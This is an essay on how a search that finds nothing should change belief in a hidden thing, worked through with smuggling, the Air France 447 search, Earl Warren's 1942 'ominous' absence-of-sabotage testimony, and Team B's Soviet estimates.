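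Because P(N) depends on the prior, a failed search doesn't always raise the probability of the concealment hypothesis. It does so only when d(hidden) is smaller than the overall chance of a find, P(H) × d. For the officers that chance is 0.11, well above their d(hidden) of 0.05. A colleague who put P(H) at only 0.1 would expect a find with probability 0.022, which is below 0.05. For her, the probability of concealment falls slightly, from 0.080 to 0.078, along with that of H. For a colleague who put P(H) at 0.9, it rises from 0.72 to 0.85 while the probability of H falls from 0.90 to 0.88. People who were already confident that there was something to find may therefore be much more convinced after a failed search that somebody is hiding it, which is consistent as long as they also become a little less sure that it exists.

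Some people will be misled by an argument that sounds valid. The argument is that the null finding supports the claim that there is a hidden load, and a hidden load is a load, so the null finding also supports the claim that there is a load. This relies on the principle that if evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms everything that follows logically from that hypothesis. *Confirmation Theory*, an encyclopedia article, lists this principle among those that the philosopher Carl Hempel endorsed in 1945.

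The principle is false if "confirms" means "raises the probability of". Earman and Salmon, in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, trace a counterexample to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and the lorry is another. If "confirms" means "makes probable", the principle is true, because H is always at least as probable as any version of it. Here H has a probability of 0.438 and the concealment hypothesis 0.427. The argument about the hidden load starts with the first meaning, but its conclusion follows only under the second.

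### Searching again

After the first search, 380 of the 390 loads still on board are in compartments. If a boat is carrying a load, the chance that it is in a compartment has therefore risen from 0.8 to 0.974. An officer who put the new figure into the formula for that same search would get a likelihood ratio of 0.93 instead of 0.78, and a probability of 0.48 for H. This would be a mistake because he would be using one null finding twice, first to infer that the smuggler must have hidden the load and then to explain why the search missed it.

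The figure of 0.974 should be used for the next search. Suppose a second team searches the lorry in the same way, with an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a compartment, and also finds nothing. The likelihood ratio for this search is 0.93. This is weaker evidence than the first search gave, because the first search has mostly ruled out the loads that officers are good at finding. The probability of H falls from 0.44 to 0.42. This time the probability of concealment falls too, from 0.427 to 0.419, because concealment is now almost the only way for H to be true. Both probabilities will keep falling with each further search that finds nothing.

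For n searches that all find nothing, the ratio is:

c × [1 − d(hidden)]ⁿ + (1 − c) × [1 − d(unhidden)]ⁿ

The correct calculation multiplies the miss probabilities together within each version, then averages the results across the versions. Averaging first would mean raising the first search's ratio, 0.78, to the power n. Cassady uses this method for a radar that takes several looks at the same patch of sky, where it is reasonable if each miss comes from noise that is different at every look. It is wrong for the lorry because it assumes that the smuggler decides again before every search whether to have built a compartment. After ten searches it would put H at 0.08 instead of the correct 0.32.

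Now suppose that the routine search can't detect compartments at all, so that d(hidden) is zero. The formula becomes:

c + (1 − c) × [1 − d(unhidden)]ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the officers repeat the search, but the first stays constant, so the ratio can never fall below c. If c is 0.8 and the prior odds are even, the odds on H can't fall below 0.8, which means the probability of H can't fall below 0.444.

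The reason is that a search of this kind cannot distinguish a lorry with cigarettes hidden in a compartment from a lorry with no cigarettes. Those two possibilities started at 0.4 and 0.5, and they stay in the ratio of 4 to 5 however many times the officers repeat the search. The search can only eliminate the 0.1 that the officers had given to cigarettes in the cargo. After that, the probability of concealment is 0.444, which is also the total probability of H.

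The floor depends on the prior as well as on c. With a prior of 0.9, the probability can't fall below 0.88, and with a prior of 0.1, it can't fall below 0.08. If only one smuggler in five used a compartment, the floor for the officers' prior would be 0.17.

This floor applies only to the routine search. Suppose the officers fetch a dog that can smell tobacco through a panel and would lead them to 60 per cent of compartments. If the dog finds nothing either, H drops from its floor of 0.44 to 0.24, which is lower than any number of routine searches could bring it.

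### Searches that share a blind spot

A detection probability of 0.05 for compartments can mean that each search has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding any compartment, perhaps because an officer might happen to lean on the right panel. It can also mean that one compartment in twenty is so badly made that the search always finds it, and that the search never finds the others. The first search has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 in either case, so a single null finding can't show which is true. If the officers search again, the ratio for the second search differs between the two cases.

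The table gives the probability of H after n searches have found nothing. The last column shows the result of wrongly multiplying 0.78 by itself.

| Searches | Fresh 5 per cent chance each time | Same 5 per cent of compartments each time | No compartment detectable | 0.78 multiplied as if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.451 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.432 | 0.445 | 0.378 |
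| 5 | 0.382 | 0.432 | 0.444 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 0.324 | 0.432 | 0.444 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.223 | 0.432 | 0.444 | 0.007 |

If the searches share a blind spot, as in the third column, the officers learn nearly everything they can from the first one. An officer who multiplied the likelihood ratios from twenty searches would be practically certain that the lorry was clean, when he should still think there was a 43 per cent chance that it wasn't.

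The hunt for Air France Flight 447 had the same structure, although nobody was hiding the wreck. Stone and colleagues dealt with it correctly for the first six days, when aircraft and ships looked for floating debris. They took the chance of missing an object from US Coast Guard tables, using a four-man raft as a stand-in for the aircraft's galley, which was about the same size. They multiplied these chances over every leg of every flight to get q, the probability of missing the debris if the search was working properly. Only then did they allow for the 0.7 probability that it wasn't:

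1 − d = 0.7 + 0.3 × q

This is the two-version formula with c = 0.7 and a detection probability of zero if the search was ineffective. Making the allowance separately on each leg would soon have caused it to disappear. For example, if each of ten legs had an even chance of missing the debris in an effective search, the correct probability that all ten miss is about 0.70, but multiplying ten separately adjusted probabilities gives 0.20.

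The beacon search shows how much a shared cause of failure can reduce the chance of detection. Each of the two beacons had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. Stone and colleagues calculated that the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently. The chance fell to 0.72 if they survived or failed together, because whatever destroyed one would also destroy the other. The researchers gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which produced an overall chance of 0.77.

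Their figures also imply a lower limit on how much silence can reduce the weight of a stretch of water. The probability that neither beacon survived is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.04, or 0.16, and in that case no ship could have heard anything, however often it passed overhead. A first silent pass multiplies the weight by 0.23. If the sensors' own misses were independent, a second silent pass would bring the combined factor down to 0.17, and later ones would bring it to just above 0.16. Multiplying 0.23 by itself for the second pass would give 0.05, which is below the limit.

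The probability that the beacons were dead should have risen when searchers heard nothing, just as the probability of concealment rises when a search finds nothing. For a wreck that was certainly within range, a month of silence would have raised it from 0.16 to 0.70. Stone and colleagues did not calculate this figure, and drew their second map instead. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, writes that it would have been better to estimate the location of the wreck and the state of the beacons together. The result would have allowed for both dead beacons and working beacons that the ships missed, and it would have given a probability of beacon failure.

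The statistician Welsh (2014), whom Stone was answering, points out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the wreckage if they had believed it couldn't be in water the ships had already covered.

### Perfect secrecy

In the bottom right-hand corner of the first table, c is 1, d(hidden) is zero and the ratio is exactly 1. Computer scientists have studied this case for its own sake, asking when one party can keep a secret so well that another party's observations are useless. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2018) gives definitions that make the connection between secrecy and evidence exact.

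They begin by showing that a secret isn't necessarily safe just because an observer can't rule anything out. Bob types a word, chosen at random, and the computer shows it on Alice's screen. Very occasionally a cosmic ray strikes and the computer shows a random word instead. Alice can be almost sure that Bob typed the word she sees, even though he could have typed any other word in the language. With illustrative figures of 1,000 possible words and a 1 per cent chance of a cosmic ray, her probability that he typed that word rises from 0.001 to 0.99.

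If a smuggler's compartment gets past half of all searches, finding nothing can't rule out a load. It is still evidence against one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 even if every smuggler uses such a compartment.

Secrecy in the stronger sense is about probabilities. In cryptography it goes back to Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which counts "concealment systems" such as invisible ink as one of three general types of secrecy system. As Halpern and O'Neill describe it, Shannon required that an observer's probability for the secret be the same after her observations as before.

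Halpern and O'Neill add a definition that doesn't mention priors. Suppose one party makes an initial choice that an observer can't see, and each choice gives a definite probability to everything the observer might later see. The observer "obtains no evidence" about the choice if every possible observation is equally probable whichever choice was made, so that all the likelihood ratios are 1. They prove that this happens exactly when the choice remains secret in the probabilistic sense for every assignment of prior probabilities to the possible choices.

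The proof needs two conditions. First, the observer must either always know what time it is or remember everything she has seen. Second, her initial choice must be independent of the other party's. If it isn't, she may learn something from what she is doing. For example, an officer who stops a particular lorry because of a tip-off already has evidence about it before he opens the doors.

The lorry's smuggler first chooses between carrying nothing, stacking cigarettes in the cargo and building them into a compartment. If the compartment is perfect, a search is as likely to find nothing when the cigarettes are in it as when there are none, so finding nothing doesn't help the officers tell those two cases apart. It is still evidence about H as a whole if some smugglers stack their cigarettes in the cargo, which is why the ratio can be 0.82 even when d(hidden) is zero. The ratio reaches 1 only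 if every smuggler uses a perfect compartment.

The definition is also demanding because it covers everything the observer sees, not just whether she finds the thing. A compartment that no search can open isn't perfectly secret if building it leaves a fresh weld on the chassis, or if drivers who have one are more nervous than drivers who don't. The likelihood ratio of the null finding may be 1 while the officers' other observations are considerable evidence. Perfect secrecy is therefore harder for a smuggler to achieve than a load that no search can find.

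### No weight and no reason to believe

If every smuggler has a perfect compartment, the ratio is 1 and a fruitless search should change nobody's mind. An officer who was already 95 per cent sure that the lorry was carrying cigarettes may stay that sure if he had a good reason, such as a reliable informant who saw the smuggler loading it. A colleague would be wrong to tell him to give up the belief because the search found nothing, since it would have found nothing anyway. But if the officer had only a hunch, the undetectable compartment gives him no further reason to believe it, even though it explains why the search failed.

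Joyce's incremental and total evidence are easy to confuse because the same words can express either. In *Confirmation and Relevance*, Salmon discusses Carnap's complaint that "confirmed" is ambiguous in this way. Similarly, "The search doesn't show that the lorry is clean" may mean that the search provided no evidence that it is, or that it provided some but not enough to overcome a high prior. Repeating the search may be enough in the second case, but in the first the officers would need a better one.

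Halpern and O'Neill give an extreme example of the difference between the strength of evidence and the probability of a hypothesis. Somebody hands you a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and you have no idea how likely each is. It lands heads 1,000 times in a row. A double-headed coin was certain to do this and a fair one had a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the evidence favors double-headed by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Yet if the prior odds that the coin was double-headed had been 1 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, they would now be even. The officers in the example of the undetectable compartment are in the opposite position. Their search gave them no evidence, but each still has a definite probability for H, which he must justify by what he knew before the search.

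## Can finding nothing count in favour of a hidden threat?

Perfect concealment raises the likelihood ratio of a null finding to 1, so the finding is not evidence either way. Some people have gone further, arguing that finding nothing makes a hidden threat more likely. The best-known case is Earl Warren's testimony to a US House committee in February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Nobody had reported any sabotage by Japanese Americans on the Pacific coast, and Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation".

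### The hearing record

Wollenberg's *Dear Earl* notes that Warren was California's attorney general at the time and became governor only in 1943, though retellings often call him the governor. Digital History's extract from the testimony, *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (1942), dates it to 21 February. In the version that Yudkowsky criticises, taken from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, Warren is responding to a questioner who points out the lack of sabotage.

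In the transcript *National Defense Migration*, Warren raises the point unprompted. He complains that many people take the lack of sabotage to mean that the enemy has planned none. To him it suggests, perhaps more than any other factor, that the sabotage "we are to get" is timed, as the attack on Pearl Harbor was. The chairman agrees, and asks whether saboteurs wouldn't be fools to reveal their plans now. Warren answers "Exactly" and adds that sporadic sabotage would have alerted the public and the federal authorities, so that a fifth column (a group secretly helping the enemy from inside a country) could achieve nothing serious when the time came.

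General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the west coast, had used the same argument four weeks earlier. *Japanese Evacuation From the West Coast*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, quotes his telephone call of 24 January to the army's provost marshal general. DeWitt found it "more or less . . . ominous" that nothing had happened. Because there had been no sporadic attempts at sabotage, he thought somebody must be exercising control and that sabotage would come on a mass scale. After speaking to Warren on 29 January, he gave his full support to removing the Japanese population from California.

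DeWitt put the argument in writing on 14 February, in his recommendation to the secretary of war. In the text that Macmillan reprints, he calls the absence of sabotage so far "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". Five days later President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which the army used to remove more than 100,000 people from their homes. Warren testified after the order, so his testimony cannot have caused it.

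### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky says that Warren had the evidence backwards. Let H be the hypothesis that a Japanese American fifth column exists, and let the null finding be that nobody has observed any sabotage. Yudkowsky's first premise is that people are more likely to observe sabotage if there is a fifth column than if there is none (d is greater than f). His second is that whenever d is greater than f, a null finding lowers the probability of H, as it did for the missing passport. He concludes that the lack of observed sabotage lowers the probability of a fifth column.

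He accepts that a fifth column might wait, which lowers d and makes the quiet weaker evidence against H. But a country without a fifth column should be at least as quiet as one whose fifth column is waiting, so the quiet still doesn't favour H. He also accepts that the quiet doesn't prove there is no fifth column.

The second premise follows from Bayes' rule, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to either reject the first premise or say that Warren was claiming something else. Readers who replied to Yudkowsky tried both.

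### When d is smaller than f

The first premise can be false. The likelihood ratio of the null finding is (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is above 1 whenever d is smaller than f. A null finding then raises the probability of H, and a find lowers it. This happens when the traces people are looking for are more common if H is false.

A reversal also has a maximum size. The detection probability can't be less than zero, so the numerator can't be more than 1:

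likelihood ratio of the null finding ≤ 1 / (1 − f)

The ratio reaches this ceiling when d is zero. The table shows the ceiling for several values of f, and the furthest a null finding could raise a prior probability of 0.1.

| f | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability of H, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.105 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.182 |
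| 0.9 | 10 | 0.526 |

If searchers would rarely report anything when H is false, their finding nothing can't count for much in favour of H, however cunning the hider is. When f is 0.05, the likelihood ratio in favour of H is at most about 1.05.

Suppose a shop owner checks whether each cashier's till balances (the figures here are illustrative). In nine months out of ten, an honest cashier miscounts change at least once and the till doesn't balance, so f is 0.9. One cashier's till has balanced every night for a month. H is the hypothesis that he is stealing and altering the receipts to hide it.

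The significance of a perfect month depends on how a thief would alter the figures. If he corrects only for the money he takes, his honest mistakes still show up as often as anyone else's, so d is also 0.9 and a perfect month has a ratio of 1. But if he tries to make the till balance every night, he also removes his honest mistakes. If he still leaves an error showing in one month out of five, d is 0.2 and a perfect month has a ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8. An owner who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that this cashier was stealing should raise it to 30 per cent after a perfect month. She should find a few small errors reassuring, because they have a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22.

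The example can be made general. Suppose that innocent traces turn up with probability f if nobody is hiding anything. If H is true, let s be the probability that the hider suppresses the innocent traces, and m the probability that the search finds a trace of what he is really doing. If these are independent:

likelihood ratio of the null finding = (1 − m) × [1 − (1 − s) × f] / (1 − f)

If a hider covers only his own tracks, s is zero and the ratio is 1 − m, which can never exceed 1 however skilful he is. For the ratio to exceed 1, he must also remove traces that would have been there without him, while leaving few of his own. If f is 0.05 and he suppresses every innocent trace, a 10 per cent chance of leaving a trace of his own still brings the ratio down to 0.95.

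The dog's silence in "Silver Blaze" is a reversal of this kind, although nobody tampers with the evidence. A racehorse vanishes from its stable at night, and the dog there makes no noise. Let H be the hypothesis that the dog knew the visitor. If the dog barks at 90 per cent of strangers and 10 per cent of people it knows (again illustrative), its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, in favour of H.

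Sherlock Holmes can reason like this because he knows from the missing horse that somebody came. Suppose instead that no horse is missing. The owner thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a stranger came, a 1 per cent chance that a friend did and a 98 per cent chance that nobody did. Even when nobody comes, the dog barks 5 per cent of the time. The dog's silence now lowers the probability that anybody came from 2 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and the probability that a friend came from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent. The silence is still evidence that the visitor was a friend rather than a stranger, but it is not evidence that a friend came rather than nobody.

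### Would an organised group have prevented sabotage?

The best defence of Warren is that his case was a reversal. If some Japanese Americans were disaffected and nobody was directing them, the argument goes, a few would have committed small acts of sabotage by February. An organised fifth column would have held its members back until the right moment. The lack of small acts would therefore suggest an organisation.

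One reply gives equal prior probabilities to an organised fifth column, a disorganised one and none at all. If the disorganised group would certainly have acted and the organised one would certainly have waited, seeing no action raises the probability of the organised group from a third to a half. That arithmetic is right, but the probability of no fifth column also rises from a third to a half, so the probability of a fifth column of either kind falls from two thirds to a half.

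DeWitt comes closer to this argument than Warren does, because he infers from the lack of sporadic sabotage that somebody is in control. For him, H is that an organisation exists, and the false-alarm probability f is the chance that somebody would have committed sabotage without one. DeWitt needs f to be high, but he gives no reason to think it was.

The value of f would have been hard to estimate. In late January 1942 Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer in southern California, estimated that about 3,500 people of Japanese descent in the United States might act as saboteurs or agents. His estimate appears in *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter of *Personal Justice Denied*, the report of the federal commission that reviewed the removals four decades later. Suppose, for illustration, that none of these people was organised and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing noticeable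 sabotage by the time of the hearing. Then f is 0.30 and the ratio can't exceed 1.42. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, f is 0.97 and the ratio can't exceed 33. So the absence of sabotage could be almost worthless or very strong evidence of an organisation, depending on a rate that nobody knew.

There are reasons to think the rate was low. Ringle believed that the large majority were at least passively loyal, and that the suspects could be identified individually. The government had also been arresting suspects since the day of Pearl Harbor. According to *Japanese Evacuation From the West Coast*, it had apprehended 1,266 Japanese aliens by 16 February. If the people most likely to act alone were in custody, we would expect quiet whether or not an organisation existed.

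The defence also works only if some organisation could restrain nearly everyone. In a written statement he added to the record after the hearing, Warren argues that Japanese associations controlled almost everything their members did. His main example is a Los Angeles produce market, where Japanese merchants signed an agreement to raise their commission, then withdrew because an association objected. This shows that the association influenced prices, but it is weak evidence that it could stop every angry young man in California from starting a fire.

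Moreover, the attack on Hawaii on 7 December had already tested the theory. Warren and the chairman agreed that sabotage would come at the same time as an attack. Hawaii had a large Japanese population, and the FBI's agent in charge there testified that there had been no sabotage during the raid. A fifth column waiting for an attack should have acted then, so d was high and the null finding was strong evidence against one in Hawaii. Curtis Munson, a businessman who had reported to the White House on Japanese Americans, saw the importance of this at once and wrote that "[a]n attack is the proof of the pudding". The finding is weaker evidence about California, where the people were different.

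Warren may not have known this. The secretary of the navy, Frank Knox, had told reporters on 15 December that Hawaii had seen some of the most effective fifth-column work of the war. The commission calls his claim unfounded, but nobody at the top of the government promptly corrected it. Anyone who believed Knox would have thought the test in Hawaii had shown the threat was real.

Warren's testimony contains a second null finding, which is a better candidate for evidence of a hidden threat. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether anyone of Japanese descent had ever given them information about disloyalty, and all of them said no. Warren found this "almost unbelievable", because Germans and Italians came forward with information all the time. Some reports would be expected even without a threat, since people in a worried community will report neighbours who have done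 nothing wrong. The absence of any reports could therefore be evidence that a group was intimidating potential informants.

But Warren had asked the wrong people. Earlier in the same testimony, he explains that the president had put the FBI in charge of investigating subversive activities and that local officers had been told not to. Informants had good reason to go elsewhere, and the commission found that they did. Ringle had built an effective network of American-born Japanese informants and shared it with the FBI, and many community leaders had volunteered information to federal agencies. The sheriffs would probably have heard little whether or not there was a hidden threat, so their answer had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

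### Other intelligence and the prior

Some replies defend Warren by pointing to information he could not have discussed in public, such as decoded Japanese diplomatic messages about spies. If there was already good evidence of a fifth column, a winter without sabotage would not have been enough to dispel the worry.

This is a reason to stay worried despite the quiet, but it doesn't support Warren's claim that the quiet was itself a reason to worry, one that convinced him more than perhaps any other factor. Yudkowsky gives the same answer and adds that Warren didn't know about the decoded messages, which were highly secret.

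Warren already had a high prior before there was any quiet to interpret. A biographical article on Bunk, a history website, quotes him warning Californians in the spring of 1941 that the totalitarian powers were attempting fifth-column activities in America, and not to be deceived into thinking otherwise. At the hearing, his evidence that Japan had planned sabotage was mostly that the Axis powers had used it elsewhere. He said that anyone who thought they had not planned it for California was living in "a fool's paradise".

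The official intelligence was less alarming. Carter (1941), in *Memorandum on C.B. Munson's Report "Japanese on the West Coast"*, told Roosevelt a month before Pearl Harbor that there would be no armed uprising, though there would undoubtedly be some sabotage paid for by Japan. Munson worked for John Franklin Carter, a journalist who ran an informal intelligence service for the president. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, thought nobody had made the security case for a mass removal. He and Ringle had also learned that Japan preferred to use white agents for espionage.

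Carter's forecast could have raised someone's prior for sabotage. But anyone who relied on it should have been a little reassured by February, because no sabotage had happened.

### Danger and probability

The remaining defence is that Warren was talking about danger. "Ominous" can mean that things are likely to turn out very badly, and the outlook can worsen even as a fifth column becomes less likely. Danger in this sense depends on expected harm, which is the harm each possibility would do multiplied by its probability, summed over all the possibilities.

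In an illustrative case, a disorganised group would do 1 unit of harm and would probably have shown itself by now, while an organised group would do 20 units and would have stayed hidden.

| | Prior probability | Chance of detection so far | Harm | Probability after the null finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.870 |
| Disorganised group | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.022 |
| Organised group | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 0.109 |

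The probability of finding nothing is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.92, and dividing by this gives the last column. The probability of any group falls from 0.20 to 0.13, but the expected harm rises from 2.1 (0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) to 2.2 (0.022 × 1 + 0.109 × 20). So the official who says a fifth column is less likely and the official who says the situation is more dangerous are both right.

The defence is therefore coherent, but the increase is tiny, and there is a general reason for this. Before anyone knows whether there will be sabotage, the expected harm is an average over the two results:

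expected harm = P(N) × (expected harm given N) + P(find) × (expected harm given a find)

Harm can't be negative, so the second term is zero or more. The first term therefore can't be larger than the whole, which means that:

expected harm given N ≤ (expected harm) / P(N)

Finding nothing can multiply the expected harm by at most 1/P(N). In the example this is 1/0.92, so no choice of harms could have raised the expected harm by more than 9 per cent. A null finding can double the expected harm only if its probability was at most a half. The limit still applies if, as Warren said, sabotage would have put the authorities on their guard, because the formula allows the harm to depend on what people observe.

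Expected harm can rise a lot if quiet was a surprise. Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for no group, 0.8 for a disorganised one and 0.1 for an organised one, with everything else the same. Then P(N) is only 0.36. The expected harm rises from 2.8 to 6.0, even though the probability that any group exists falls from 0.90 to 0.72. An official who had been nearly certain of amateur sabotage would be right to be alarmed by its absence.

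Warren didn't say that he had expected amateur sabotage, and his exchange with the chairman makes the problem worse. If saboteurs would be fools to act early, everyone should have expected quiet whether there was a competent fifth column or none at all. The more obvious it is that the enemy would wait, the closer P(N) is to 1 and the less the quiet can add to anyone's fears. Anyone who thought after eleven quiet weeks that the danger justified removing 100,000 people should have thought very nearly the same before those weeks began.

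It is also doubtful that Warren meant only this, because he was answering people who questioned whether there was any plan for sabotage, and an argument that assumes one gives them no reason to change their minds. Some of his words do fit the defence. He speaks of "the sabotage that we are to get", as if only its timing were in question, and says that the Axis powers had "unquestionably" planned it. Having assumed a plan, he could use the lack of sabotage so far to work out what sort of enemy he was facing, as Holmes did in the case of the missing horse.

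DeWitt's written version is less ambiguous. He calls the lack of sabotage a "confirming indication" that sabotage will happen, which is a claim about probability. *Executive Order 9066* observes that this was his best argument that an organised plan existed, and that it would be hard to find a "less professional piece of military reasoning".

### Team B and the missing submarine detectors

A more careful version of the argument appeared in 1976, when the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic aims. According to the panel's declassified report, the Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways of finding submarines other than by listening for them, but American intelligence had not identified any such system in use. Team B found this hard to understand, given the effort involved. It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed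 some systems and would deploy more in the next few years.

Critics are slightly unfair to treat this as another case of taking a lack of evidence for proof. The report says only that a system could exist, and its argument starts from a positive fact, the spending. Large research programmes often produce something, so the spending justifies a fairly high prior. It would be a mistake to think that failing to see a system raises the probability further.

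Suppose the spending justified a probability of 0.7 that the Soviet Union had deployed a system. Suppose also that American intelligence could not see half of such systems and would detect the other half 80 per cent of the time. Then d, the probability of detecting a deployed system, is 0.4, and seeing nothing lowers the probability of a deployed system from 0.70 to 0.58. The probability of an invisible system rises from 0.35 to 0.49, just as a failed search makes a secret compartment more likely. But the probability that there is no system also rises, from 0.30 to 0.42.

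The solution to Team B's puzzle is either that the Soviet Union had a system nobody had seen or that the research had not worked. The passage emphasises the first, although the second explains the null finding at least as well. Detecting a submerged submarine without sound is difficult, and a government can spend heavily on a difficult problem for years without solving it.

Finding nothing would count in favour of a working Soviet system only if American intelligence were less likely to notice anything when the Soviet Union had such a system than when it had none. This could happen if a country held observable trials while it was still experimenting, then stopped or hid them once it had something worth protecting. If American analysts had watched such trials for years and seen them suddenly stop, the absence of further trials could have been evidence of success. But the analysts would have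 needed a record of the earlier trials to judge how surprising their absence was, and they would have had to compare success with the possibility that the Soviet Union had cancelled the project.

### Signs of hiding

Trials that suddenly stop, altered receipts and a frightened informant are all observations separate from the null finding. They are easy to confuse with it because they often turn up in the same search. Each needs its own likelihood ratio, calculated on the assumption that the search has found nothing. That ratio is then multiplied by the ratio for the null finding.

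Suppose that a search finds nothing, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, but the searchers see somebody burning papers, which they think is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false. The combined ratio is 2.7, so the probability of H goes up, but only because of the burning. If it turns out that the office burns its waste every Friday, the second ratio returns to 1 and the combined ratio falls to 0.9, which makes H slightly less probable than it was before the search.

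DeWitt claimed to have many signs of this kind. The Western Defense Command's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation From the West Coast, 1942*, lists illicit radio signals, hundreds of nightly reports of signal lights, and submarine attacks on nearly every ship that left a west coast port in the weeks after Pearl Harbor. It also describes an FBI raid near Monterey that found more than 60,000 rounds of ammunition and many rifles and shotguns. If enemy agents had been signalling to submarines, those signals would have been far stronger evidence than any lack of sabotage.

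Most of the reported evidence was false. *Japanese Evacuation From the West Coast* says that no Japanese vessels had been near the coast in the month before DeWitt's warning of 24 January, and that investigators found no basis for any claim of signalling to ships. The Federal Communications Commission discovered that the army and navy were reporting each other's broadcasts as Japanese. Hoover pointed out that the guns seized around San Francisco were small-calibre weapons of the sort any farmer might own. He also mocked the army over a supposed case of power-line sabotage in which cattle had been scratching their backs on the wires.

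DeWitt had only reports of signals, and frightened people make such reports whether or not there are any spies. The likelihood ratio of a report of strange lights was therefore close to 1, even though that of a real signal would have been very high. On 24 January he cited the radio traffic as proof of enemy activity and also called the lack of sabotage ominous. Both claims can be true, since a disciplined group might send messages and put off its sabotage. But he had stopped asking what the coast would have looked like if there had been no fifth column.

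One committee member, Congressman Arnold, did ask Warren a question of this kind. Warren had brought maps showing Japanese farms near airfields, railways, highways, power lines and oil fields, and argued that their locations were more than coincidence. Arnold asked whether the farmers might have been shrewd investors who expected land near aircraft factories to rise in value. Warren conceded that this "could be", but he doubted it.

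Arnold's question is about the denominator of the ratio, the probability of the same pattern if nobody was plotting anything. Warren's list of strategic places was so long that farming in California without being near one would have been difficult. His strongest evidence came from Santa Barbara County, where there were Japanese farms around the oil fields and airfields of one valley but none in an equally fertile valley without such sites. Even this is hard to weigh without knowing how many valleys he could have chosen from, or why farmers had settled where they did.

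Similarly, a government's obstruction of weapons inspectors is evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that governments hiding weapons obstruct inspectors more often than governments with none.

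## Where the prior probability of concealment comes from and how much it decides

The customs officers in the lorry example already had a concealment share, because they thought four in five smugglers used secret compartments. An analyst who suspects a government of running a secret weapons programme seldom has such a figure, and she needs two priors: P(H), the probability that the programme exists, and c, the probability that the government would be hiding it from inspectors if it existed. People often confuse the two. A government's strong motive to hide a programme is a reason to set c high, but it is not evidence that the programme exists.

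### How much the two priors decide

Suppose two analysts follow the same inspections, and both start with P(H) at 0.5. (The figures in this and the later examples are illustrative.) Both give each visit a 0.9 chance of finding an unhidden programme and no chance of finding a hidden one. The first analyst sets c at 0.9 and the second sets it at 0.1. After one visit that finds nothing, the first puts P(H) at 0.476 and the second at 0.160. However many more visits find nothing, the first will never go below 0.47 or the second below 0.09.

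As with the lorry, the likelihood ratio can't fall below c, so the odds on H end up at the prior odds times c. The table shows where analysts with different priors finish after unlimited null findings.

| P(H) before any search | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

In the right-hand column, every analyst finishes close to where she started. If she reports a 47 per cent chance of a programme after years of inspections, that figure is her prior of 50 per cent, slightly reduced, although it sounds as though the inspections produced it. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the programme but thought hiding unlikely would also finish at 47 per cent, for different reasons. Readers can't tell the two cases apart unless the analyst gives her priors for both the programme and concealment.

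People with different priors will come to agree after seeing enough of the same evidence only if that evidence can distinguish between the remaining possibilities. Bayesians often appeal to this convergence to answer worries about priors, but these inspections can't distinguish a hidden programme from no programme. The two analysts come to agree that the programme is almost certainly hidden if it exists, but they still disagree about whether it exists. To settle that, they would need a better search or information about c, such as how this government had treated its earlier secret projects.

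### Raising c after the search

A third analyst sets P(H) at 0.3 and c at 0.2, with the same detection probabilities. In a thousand cases like this one, 60 governments would have a hidden programme, 240 would have an unhidden one and 700 would have none. Inspectors would find 216 of the 240 and miss 24. They would find nothing in the other 784 cases. In 84 of those, the government would have a programme, so a null finding should lower P(H) to 0.11.

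Instead the analyst says that the inspectors found nothing because the programme must be hidden. He sets c at 1, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 and lets him keep P(H) at 0.3. But this requires 300 hidden programmes in the thousand cases, and he started with 60. After the search, he can raise the probability that the programme is hidden if it exists from 0.2 to 60/84, or 0.71. As with the lorry, he should use the new figure when interpreting the next visit.

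His mistake also breaks the rule that the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the search results, must average to the prior. Before the visit, he thought there was a 0.216 chance of a find, which would have made him certain of H. If he stays at 0.3 when the inspectors find nothing, his average posterior is 0.216 × 1 + 0.784 × 0.3, or about 0.45. This exceeds his prior of 0.3 because a find would raise his confidence but an empty search wouldn't lower it.

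The simplest safeguard is to ask him for c before the inspectors set out. If he had really thought c was 1, he would have told them the trip was pointless.

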